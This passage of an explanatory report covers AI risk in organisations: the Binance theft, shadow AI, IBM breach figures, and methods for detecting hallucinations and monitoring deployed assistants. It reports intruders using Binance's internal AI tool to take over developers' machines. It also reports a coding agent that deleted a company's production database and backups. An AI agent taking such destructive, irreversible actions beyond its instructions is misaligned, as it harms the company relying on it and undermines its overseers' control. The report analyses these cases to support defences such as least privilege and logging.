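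Some states, by contrast, have tightened their rules. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Since October, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose good test results, while the privilege ruling in *Mobley* lets them withhold bad ones.

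## Misuse by intruders and by staff: the Binance theft and unapproved AI tools

On 29 October 2026 intruders stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Nine days earlier they had used one of the company's AI tools to help them reach two engineers' computers. This misuse could have happened without any faulty output, such as an invented reference or a biased score. The same is true of employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved.

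### Five months inside Binance

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises Binance's report of 3 November. The intrusion began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the software that stores and moves cryptocurrency, downloaded a program that the intruders had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the intruders had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they took over the computer of a second engineer, who thought he was applying for a job elsewhere. On 20 October they used that computer and "an internal AI tool" to gain control of two wallet developers' machines.

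An internal alert about large transfers revealed the theft quickly, but the thieves still took 233 million units of the currency XRP in the first four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

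*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

The intruders had almost five months from June, and nine days from the first known misuse of the AI tool, before an alert went off. That alert was about money and would have gone off even if no AI had been involved. An alert on 20 October would have been far more valuable, but it is unclear whether one was feasible, because an intruder working from an engineer's own computer can look a lot like the engineer.

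Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the intruders also destroyed tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder. Binance at first blamed one compromised laptop and later found more points of entry. The destroyed traces are a good reason to keep logs on a separate system, where someone who controls an employee's computer can't delete them.

### How much the AI mattered

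*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer in June downloaded the tampered program while trying to install an AI coding tool, and that Binance dealt with that computer. He could have made the same mistake while looking for any popular software. The article therefore supports a weaker claim than its headline, which attributes the hack to employees' habit of letting AI write software from plain-language instructions.

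24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees about this case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was the intruders' use of the victim's AI, and that none of the other steps "required a model".

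Zhao and Segal could both be right, since Zhao was talking about hacking in general, but Segal's account fits the known facts of the theft better. Even the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation overseen by people, according to an analyst Greig cites. Both men have an interest in their explanations, since blaming AI draws attention away from Binance's own controls, and Segal's company makes software that detects suspicious activity on video calls.

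Neither of them establishes whether the theft would have failed without the internal tool. The tool was essential if the intruders had no other route to the wallet developers' machines; otherwise, it saved them some time. Segal also lists an overly broad permission among the conventional weaknesses the intruders used, so removing the AI would have left other weaknesses in place.

### What Binance's customers did

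Binance froze withdrawals after the theft and promised to repay everyone. When it restored them on 1 November, customers took out $3.6 billion more than they put in, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). That was about 2% of the $171 billion Binance had held on 28 October. Two days later, net withdrawals were $4.72 billion, or about 3%, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). Binance also lost some market share, according to Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026).

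These losses are small for a theft of this size, but they measure customers' reliance on Binance rather than their trust in it. One investment chief told The Straits Times his firm would stay because anyone who wants to trade cryptocurrency has to be on Binance. Another firm, which kept about a quarter of its trading capital there, planned to cut that by roughly a third and otherwise keep using the exchange as before. The promise of repayment also gave customers less reason to leave, whatever they thought of Binance's security. The counts come from Binance itself, and one of its chief executives said some of the withdrawals were transfers between Binance wallets.

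The figures are even weaker evidence about trust in Binance's use of AI. The company published the $3.6 billion figure two days before its report on the intrusion, and the $4.72 billion figure appeared the same day as the report. Most customers who withdrew money therefore did so before they could have read Binance's account of the AI tool.

### AI tools that the employer has not approved

Segal points out that employees at Binance or elsewhere who suspect a job interview was a trap have to admit to job hunting to report it. He has no evidence that this delayed anything at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

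Employees who use unapproved AI tools have a similar reason to keep quiet. Security specialists call such use shadow AI, which IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) describes as downloading or using AI tools without approval. Most of these employees presumably mean no harm. A salesperson might paste in a customer list to draft some emails, or a programmer might submit the company's source code to find a bug.

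In either case the tool's supplier receives a copy of the data. The terms the employee accepted, which the employer may never have read, determine how long the supplier keeps the data and whether it may train a model on them. A product that is safe enough under a company contract can therefore be a problem when an employee uses it through a personal account. BigID (2025), which sells data-security software, reports that IBM's 2025 study found that customers' personal data were involved in 65% of shadow AI incidents, compared with just over half of all breaches.

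Managers rarely see employees using unapproved AI tools. A free account produces no invoice, and a visit to a chatbot looks much like other web browsing. If the employee uses a personal phone, the company's network has no record of it. The manager sees only the work, which may be better than usual and finished sooner. At West Midlands Police, even the chief constable didn't know that a member of staff had used Copilot.

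Strict rules could make this worse. If a company threatens to dismiss anyone who uses an unapproved tool, some people will stop, but others will secretly switch to their phones. A rule that comes with an approved alternative and a safe way to report mistakes seems more likely to reduce actual use, including use that managers don't know about.

### What IBM's 2026 study measured

IBM's annual data breach study with the Ponemon Institute is the most widely quoted source of numbers on this subject. The 2026 edition covers three different things that news reports tend to treat as one.

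| What IBM counted | Whose AI it was | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled breaches, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware | The attacker's | One in four malicious breaches |
| Breaches that targeted AI models or applications | The victim's | More than 20% of organisations |
| Security incidents involving shadow AI | A tool that staff used without approval | 43% of incidents |

The first two results come from IBM (2026) and the third from Cybersecurity Dive's summary of the study. The Binance theft doesn't fit well into any of the three rows, because the intruders used the victim's AI to reach something else.

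AI-enabled breaches rose by 56% in a year, which implies they made up about 16% of malicious breaches in the previous study. They cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. AI may not account for all of the difference, since attackers may use it more often against large companies, whose breaches would be expensive anyway.

Sources differ on what the 43% figure measures. Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, describes it as a share of breaches, up from 20% the previous year, whereas Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents. An incident, such as an employee uploading a contract, may not lead to a breach. Either way, the figure comes from 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't show how many companies have a shadow AI problem. It also can't show that shadow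 AI makes a breach more likely, which would require a comparison with companies that had no breach. Some of the increase may also be due to investigators starting to ask about AI.

Similar problems affect a popular figure from the 2025 edition, that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper controls on access to AI. VentureBeat (2025) reports that 13% of the 600 organisations studied had had such an incident, so the 97% describes fewer than 80 organisations. The figure would be strong evidence for access controls only if organisations without an incident were much more likely to have them. A further 8% didn't know whether anyone had compromised them through AI. I find this more informative, because an organisation that doesn't know probably doesn't keep the records it would need to find out.

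IBM's figures measure only frequency and cost. Nobody seems to have measured what customers think when they learn that an employee put their data into an unapproved chatbot, and many would never find out. Companies do, however, cite data exposure as a reason for withdrawing AI agents.

### The deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deleted a company's production database and its backups. An intruder might have done the same deliberately, but this was not misuse under the definition used here because nobody had used the agent against its purpose or the company's rules.

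I think the definition of misuse should exclude cases where an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the remedies differ. A company can lock out an intruder or retrain an employee, but neither helps when the agent itself makes the error. If whoever gave the agent its permissions broke a rule in doing so, that is misuse. Otherwise, it is poor system design.

The agent's error was disastrous because the agent had excessive permissions. The error would have done no harm if the agent had been able to read the database but not delete from it, or if it had worked on a copy. If the company had kept the backups under a separate account, it would still have lost the database but could have restored it.

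Least privilege, the security practice of giving each person or program only the access its task requires, helps with both this case and the Binance theft. It limits what an agent can destroy by accident and what an intruder can do after taking control of the agent, so nobody has to predict which will happen.

### The traces that misuse leaves

Tests of answer quality cannot detect misuse because they only compare an answer with a question or a source document, so the evidence must come from other records. Suppose an engineer asks an internal assistant which colleagues maintain the payment system, and it gives the right names. If an intruder asks the same question from the engineer's account and gets the same names, the test gives both answers the same score. When staff use an unapproved tool, the company doesn't even have the answers to test.

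| Trace | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs, which record who used which tool or file, and when | An account that opens systems its owner doesn't work on | An intruder who keeps to the owner's usual systems and hours |
| Unusual volumes | Thousands of customer records read in one night | The same records read slowly over several months |
| Spending | Expense claims for unapproved subscriptions, or a sudden jump in a usage bill | Free accounts, and those that staff pay for themselves |
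| Data-transfer alerts, from software that inspects what leaves the network | A confidential file on its way to a chatbot's website | Personal phones, and text that someone has retyped |

Access logs are the most useful of these for an AI agent, but only if they identify the person behind each request. If an agent handles everyone's requests through one shared account, the log will show that the agent opened a file but not who asked it to. The log also has to record the agent's actions, since a harmless-looking request can lead to a long series of them. Even a complete log would not have flagged the deleted database as a break-in, because the account that deleted it had permission to do so.

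False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an intruder is using one of their accounts today. A detection system that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts will produce about 50 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be real. Staff who investigate 50 innocent colleagues a day will soon stop checking alerts closely.

Requiring two different signals, such as an unusual volume and an unusual system, greatly reduces false alarms. If both signals have the same error rates and are independent, the company can expect one false alarm every two days, and about 62% of the alerts on a day with an intruder will be real, but the chance of catching the intruder falls from 90% to 81%. In practice the signals are not independent, because an employee who starts a new project may trigger both.

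Alerts also take time to act on. Binance's alert worked, but the company still lost billions, partly because suspending withdrawals did not stop every unauthorised transfer. When an action takes minutes and is hard to reverse, a limit set beforehand is more useful than a warning afterwards. A company can require a second person to approve deletions of live data or transfers above a set amount. This slows legitimate work, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few actions that could do the most damage.

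## Checking live answers for hallucinations

To find a hallucination, a company has to examine the answer itself. Access logs can help it find an intruder, but they record a reply that invents a refund rule in the same way as any other completed reply. Staff can check a report with 100 references by hand, but not the 10,000 answers a support bot sends each day, so companies use automatic checks. Most of these are one of three types.

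| Check | What it needs | What it produces | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding check | The answer, and the documents it should rest on | A verdict on each claim | Several model calls per answer, plus any searches | Errors in the documents |
| Semantic entropy | The question, and a model that can answer it repeatedly | A score for how much the answers disagree | About ten extra answers per question, and the work of comparing them | An error that the model repeats |
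| Judge model | The question, the answer and grading instructions | A grade, usually with a reason | At least one model call per answer | Errors that the judge model would make too |

The families overlap in practice. For example, most grounding checks use a judge model for their last step.

### Grounding checks

Suppose an airline's bot tells a customer, "You can claim the bereavement fare up to 90 days after your flight, and you will need a death certificate." A grounding check handles this answer in three steps.

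1. A language model splits the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. Here they are the 90-day deadline and the need for a certificate.
2. Software looks for the passage most relevant to each claim. If the bot uses retrieval-augmented generation, the search can start with the passages it fetched for the question.
3. A model compares each claim with its passage and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

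If the policy page requires customers to apply before they travel and to send a certificate, the check flags the deadline given in the answer and passes the statement about the certificate. Someone can then correct the deadline and keep the rest of the answer.

But if the policy page is out of date, the check will pass a wrong answer that matches it. It can also pass an answer that omits an important exception, because the passage supports everything the answer does include. And it will flag a true claim if the search misses the document that supports it.

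Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a grounding check for answers that cite public sources. For each claim, a model plans up to five rounds of web searches and stops when it has enough evidence. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A judge model then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one case, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark but wrongly added that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

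The check has to read the full text to catch errors like that. An older tool, SAFE, relies on the short extracts a search engine returns, which may leave out the table or footnote needed to verify the claim.

To test their automatic check, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label just over 120 claims about research papers. This took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The check agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The OpenAI model cost about three times as much as the new check. The difference in agreement between those two is only three or four claims, so the new check's lower cost is the more certain advantage.

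### Semantic entropy

For some questions, there is no document to check the answer against. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to estimate from the answers alone whether a model is guessing. The method targets what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model was asked repeatedly, in the same words, which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

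1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, their semantic entropy, H, is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of 8, 1 and 1, H is about 0.64, and for groups of 4, 3 and 3 it is about 1.09. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. A company can set a threshold for H above which the bot declines to answer or passes the question to staff.

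Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of tasks and models. An older version of entropy, which also counts differences in wording, scored 0.69.

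Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. In one example, the model gave a full launch date in some answers and only the year in others, and the method treated this as a disagreement. A more serious weakness is that a model that repeats the same error ten times gets a score of 0, the same as if it had repeated the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues stated that their method does not help with such errors.

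Tests in 2026 were much less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, mainly with small, openly available models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on the task and the model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *BEACON* (2026) measured 0.60 for the same method. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reported scores between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of tasks.

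One explanation is that models often repeat their mistakes. Questions whose sampled answers all fall into a single group get a score of 0, and they made up between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the dataset.

The grouping method probably also lowered the scores. Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers that a language model judged to imply each other. Pawar and colleagues instead converted answers to vectors and grouped those with similar vectors, which can put two answers together even if they give different years. They also tested a variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of forming groups. On two sets of tasks where the standard method scored 0.49 and 0.50, this variant scored 0.75 and 0.77 using the same sampled answers, so GPT-5.4's answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. A company that wants to use semantic entropy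 should first test whether its software separates answers that differ only in a date or an amount.

Many suppliers also report the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). A low probability for a year suggests a guess, even if every answer contains the same year. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token probabilities and the consistency between answers. It was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons and close to the best in most of the others, but it needs human-labelled examples from the company's own field. *BEACON* combined 31 signals and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.82 in its best run. Such combinations can still miss an error that the model repeats in every answer with high probability.

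Generating extra answers may not be worth the added computation. When Li and colleagues tested one Llama model on general questions, the token probabilities of a single answer scored 0.76, while semantic entropy, which compares several answers, scored 0.63. Asking the model how confident it is also takes little computation, but on another Llama model this scored 0.58, while simpler ways of comparing several answers scored 0.68 or 0.69.

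### Judge models

A judge model can grade almost any answer, so it is the most flexible of the three checks. The company writes instructions that define a hallucination and list the possible grades. For each answer, the judge model receives the question, the answer and any reference material, and returns a grade. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They gave it reference answers and, when available, known wrong answers.

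Without reference material, the judge model can only compare the answer with what it learned in training. If it learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer, the answer will pass.

The strictness of the instructions also matters, as it did in the study of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues. Detection is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. If a document mentions Paris and the summary calls it the capital of France, the addition is unsupported but true, and few readers would object. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that a judge model did substantially better when it could consult human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

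Judge models also have biases unrelated to accuracy. When they compare two answers, they tend to favour the one that comes first, the longer one, or one that the same model wrote. A company can reduce the order bias by presenting each pair in both orders, and the bias towards a model's own answers by using a judge model from a different developer. Length bias is harder to reduce because an invented rule with three plausible conditions may look more thorough than a correct one-sentence answer.

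Before relying on a judge model, a company should compare the model's grades with people's grades, but a single agreement figure can be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, a judge model that passes every answer will agree with a careful person 99% of the time. The company will learn much more by measuring both the share of hallucinations the model catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

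An update to the judge model can change these figures. If the judge becomes more lenient, it will flag fewer answers, and managers may think the bot has improved. Bajaj treats broken evaluation as a separate class of failure, one that is always silent because the faulty part is the one that should raise the alarm. Mixing in answers with known errors every month is a simple precaution. If the judge model catches 90 of 100 planted errors in January and 60 in June, it needs attention, whether or not the bot has changed.

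### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates range from under 1% to 60%, largely because benchmarks use different questions and count different things. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis, Fan and colleagues, and AIgazine, which summarises OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.2. Only the first row covers models from late 2026.

| Test | Task | What the rate counts | Result |
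|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions that the model may decline | Wrong answers, as a share of questions it did not get right | 4% for two versions of Gemini 4, the lowest |
| HalluHard | Conversations about law, medicine, research and programming | Mostly individual claims | About 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, 60% without |
| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 | Prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations | Individual claims | 0.8% |
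| The same test | The same prompts | Responses with at least one major error | 5.8% |
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics | Individual claims | About 1% for the GPT-5 family |

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 it didn't get right, or about 57%. The two Gemini models can't have given more than about four wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 still has the highest net score because it gets so many questions right.

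As with AI scribes, the error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with seven claims has about a 5.5% chance of containing at least one error. That is close to the 5.8% in the table, although OpenAI may not have counted the same errors in both figures.

Models make more errors on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. LongFact's questions are about topics that many websites cover, whereas Fan and colleagues chose specialised ones, including research papers with as few as five citations. Web search halved Opus 4.5's error rate, but in many cases a model still cited a real source and added details that were not in it. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

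Benchmark designers make their tests harder as models improve. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate, replaced its dataset with a larger and harder one.

OpenAI said when it announced GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune (2026), so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical report on the model did not always explain its evaluations properly.

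An airline has to grade a random sample of its own bot's answers to find out how often the bot invents a refund rule, because none of these rates measures that. How useful an automatic check will be also depends on how often this happens.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bot gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them (1%) contain a hallucination. A checker catches 90% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. It raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real. The intruder detection system had the same problem because intrusions are also rare.

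| Answers with a hallucination | Good answers wrongly flagged | Alarms per 10,000 answers | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,350 | 67% |
| 30% | 5% | 3,050 | 89% |

The same checker can therefore look excellent on a difficult benchmark and poor in a live system whose answers are usually right. If a company improves its bot, a larger share of the checker's alarms will be false, even though the checker is as good as before.

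The example also assumes a better checker than any of the 13 methods that Pawar and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4. Catching 90% of errors while flagging 5% of good answers requires an AUROC of at least 0.855. The best method reached 0.81, and only on one set of tasks.

### Blocking, reviewing or counting

If the company blocks every flagged answer, 10 hallucinations get through instead of 100, and the rate among the answers that customers see falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But the company also withholds 495 good answers, or 5.5 for each hallucination it stops. Blocking therefore makes sense only if a hallucination does more than 5.5 times as much harm as withholding a good answer. A false promise of a refund might well do that much harm, but a wrong closing time probably would not. Withholding an answer does less harm if the bot can show the customer the relevant policy page instead.

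Alternatively, the company can send flagged answers to an employee. Reviewing 585 alarms at three minutes each takes about 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000 answers. About one in every six or seven alarms is a real error, versus one in every 100 answers overall. But reviewers may grow careless if most alarms are false, as with intruder alerts. A grounding check makes their work easier because it can show the doubtful claim next to the relevant passage, whereas semantic entropy gives only a score. Review also delays the reply, so it suits a refund decision sent by email better than a live chat.

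A company that only wants to count errors can tolerate many false alarms, but it must correct for them. The checker flags 5.85% of answers, almost six times the true rate of 1%. If *a* is the share of answers flagged, the estimated share with a hallucination is (*a* − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives 1%. A small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. If the checker flags 5.5% of good answers instead of 5%, the same number of alarms would mean a true rate of only about 0.4%.

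Counting alarms is better at showing changes. If the hallucination rate doubled to 2%, alarms would rise from about 585 to 670, much more than chance would normally produce. But a change in what customers ask could cause a similar rise, so someone would still need to read some of the flagged answers.

Staff should also read some of the unflagged answers, because these include the hallucinations the checker missed. In this example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged answers contain one, so a random sample of 300 has about a 28% chance of including any. Planting errors takes less work and can be used to estimate how many hallucinations the checker misses, as long as the planted errors resemble the bot's real mistakes.

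## Monitoring a deployed system: methods, duties and evidence

Hallucination checkers grade individual answers, but a company also has to decide who gets a new assistant first, what to compare its results with, and when to switch it off. Suppose an online retailer receives 10,000 customer questions a day, 80% about deliveries and 20% about refunds. Staff answer them now, and the retailer wants an AI assistant to take over. The company doesn't yet know that the assistant gets 1% of delivery questions and 6% of refund questions wrong, which would give 200 wrong answers a day, or 2% overall.

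### From a hidden trial to full release

The retailer starts with a shadow deployment, in which the assistant drafts a reply to every customer question but customers receive only the replies that employees write. Staff then review the pairs of replies that differ in meaning. This reveals questions that the tests missed and subjects on which the company has no written policy. A week of this at Anysphere might have revealed that nobody agreed on how many devices a Cursor subscription covered.

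A difference doesn't prove that the assistant is wrong, since the employee may have made the mistake. The comparison also misses any error that both make. It can't show how customers would react to the assistant's replies, what they would ask next, or whether they would try to trick it.

The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new system. If the retailer picks 5% of customers at random, the assistant will give about 10 wrong answers a day instead of 200. Assigning customers rather than individual questions lets the retailer see who has to write again. Suppose 10% of customers served by staff write again within a week, compared with 12% of those served by the assistant. The retailer would need about 2,200 customers in the trial for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reaching that number at 500 customers a day would take four or five days, plus a week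 to see who writes again.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of customers. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had many users, but it measured whether they liked the answers. A customer falsely promised a refund will like the answer too, so the retailer should follow each case until it has paid or refused the refund.

Full release exposes faults too rare to show up in the trial. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 would occur about once every 20 days during the trial and about once a day afterwards. Heavy load, seasonal questions and customers who share tricks also appear mainly at this stage. However, the retailer loses its comparison group unless staff continue to serve a few customers, perhaps 2%. Without that group, it would struggle to tell whether the assistant or Christmas caused a rise in repeat contacts in December.

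### Sampled review, complaints and rollback

Each week, employees read a random sample of the assistant's answers. They can catch errors that read smoothly and answers that omit exceptions. But if 4 of 200 answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so one week's review would often miss a doubling of the error rate. If a month's review finds 16 errors in 800 answers, the range narrows to about 1.1% to 3.2%.

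A random sample of 200 answers would include only about 40 refund answers, although refund errors probably cost the most. The retailer can instead review 100 delivery answers and 100 refund answers, then weight each error rate by that type's share of all answers. If one delivery answer and six refund answers are wrong, the raw error rate is 3.5%, but the correct estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%.

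Complaints reveal errors that customers discover themselves, as Moffatt did at Air Canada, but they undercount those errors. If one misled customer in 20 complains, 200 wrong answers lead to only ten complaints, scattered among the ordinary ones. Staff should mark every complaint in which a customer quotes the assistant and link it to the original conversation. An employee should answer these complaints, because the assistant may repeat its error.

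If an update causes trouble, the retailer can roll back to the previous version only if it has kept everything that shaped the old answers, including the model version, instructions, policy documents and search settings. A company that rents its model also needs the supplier to keep offering the old version.

Rolling back an update also helps diagnose the fault. If the wrong refund answers stop, the update probably caused them. If they continue, the fault is older or lies elsewhere. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence, because the earlier version may have the same fault but draw fewer complaints. The March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but users had objected to it much less.

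A rollback doesn't cancel promises the assistant has already made, so the retailer still has to search its logs for everyone who received the wrong rule and decide whether to honour it. An incident report should then record the first wrong answer, the first warning, the number of people affected, and what the company changed. A year of these reports might show that most incidents began with an outdated page, or that warnings take three weeks to reach the right team.

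### What to watch in each layer

These stages need data from different parts of the system. Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers, which for the retailer would look like this:

| Layer | What to watch | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing: data on their way to the model | The age and completeness of policy pages, and the mix of questions | A refund page that nobody updated |
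| Inference: from prepared input to answer | Whether the search found the right page, and whether the answer matches it | An invented refund rule |
| Agentic: planning and the use of tools | Each action the assistant takes | A correct reply, after the assistant has issued the refund twice |
| Serving infrastructure: computers and networks | Availability, load and delays | A search service that stops responding at busy times |
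| Application and business: what follows from the answer | Repeat contacts, refunds, complaints and results by group | One group of customers who have to write more often |

The agentic layer exists only if the assistant can take actions as well as answer questions. Access logs belong to several layers and can also reveal misuse.

A fault in one layer often becomes visible in another. If the search service stops responding every evening, the model may answer without documents and invent rules. A checker at the inference layer would flag the invented rules, but an engineer would need the server records to see why they cluster in the evening. Monitoring that covers every layer seems to be rare. None of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers all five layers, and only eight cover four.

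The retailer should also split its results by group, because an average can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose 4% of customers write in a second language, and the rate at which the assistant solves their problems falls from 88% to 68%. If the rate for everyone else stays at 90%, the overall rate drops only from 89.9% to 89.1%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation.

Small groups are also the hardest to protect with a canary release. Only about 20 of these customers a day would be in the 5% trial, so detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to 12% among them would take more than three months. The retailer could put a larger share of the group in the trial, but that would expose more of them to any fault. Reviewing extra conversations from the group, as with refunds, does not add to that exposure.

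A company can often tell from a message that the writer is using a second language, but it may have no record of the writer's ethnicity or disability. In Europe, privacy law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, allows more suppliers and deployers to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

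### Measuring drift

Sampled review needs weeks to reveal a change in the error rate, but software can count the types of question immediately. Companies therefore use the mix of questions as an early warning of drift. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here *e* is the expected share of each type, usually taken from launch or another normal period, and *a* is its actual share now. If refund questions rise from 20% to 40%, the split between delivery and refund questions changes from 80/20 to 60/40, and

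PSI = (0.6 − 0.8) ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.058 + 0.139 ≈ 0.20

Neither term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, so a rise in one type never cancels a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. A result of 0.20 is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether customers are worse off.

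| What happens | PSI | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| The mix stays at 80/20 | 0 | 200 |
| Refund questions double, to 60/40 | 0.20 | 300 |
| Refund questions become rare, at 94/6 | 0.19 | 130 |
| The mix stays at 80/20, but a new refund policy makes half of the refund answers wrong | 0 | 1,080 |

The second and third rows have almost the same PSI, but errors rise in one and fall in the other. The last row is by far the worst, and PSI doesn't detect the problem at all. The questions in that row are the same but the right answers have changed, which is called concept drift. Detecting it requires someone to know the new right answers. Only two of the sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues monitor concept drift.

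Chance can also produce a high PSI. If the retailer sorts questions into ten topics and receives only 50 questions on a quiet day, the PSI will average about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. The formula also breaks down if nobody asked about a topic at launch, because *e* is then zero. Analysts usually add a small number or merge topics, but merging can hide the new questions they most need to see.

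### Alert fatigue

Checking more measures produces more false alarms. Suppose the retailer checks ten measures for each of six groups every day, and each check has a 5% chance of sending an alert when nothing is wrong. Those 60 checks will produce about three false alerts a day. Naveed and colleagues list badly set thresholds as a cause of alert fatigue, in which engineers become desensitised to warnings.

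If the retailer sends an alert only when a measure crosses its threshold two days in a row, false alerts fall to about one a week, assuming the days are independent. A day's delay is acceptable for a change in the mix of questions, but not for an assistant that has begun to issue refunds twice. Immediate alerts are best reserved for serious failures that someone can stop, with everything else in a weekly report.

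Monitoring would still need people even if the software improved. Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting are mostly automatic, but that setting up the monitors and working out what went wrong still depend heavily on staff. An alert sent to a shared inbox may be useless if no named person is responsible for acting on it.

### How little evidence there is

Each of these methods is plausible, but few studies have tested them in practice. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Of those, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

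Most of the 45 are suppliers' websites, which are unlikely to report careful trials. One supplier reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but this does not show that the product catches faults. The academic publications provide better evidence. Of the 24 that present a method, 21 evaluate it, and eight tested it in live use. However, the evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as a monitor's accuracy or speed, and rarely measure the effects on the business or on the people using it.

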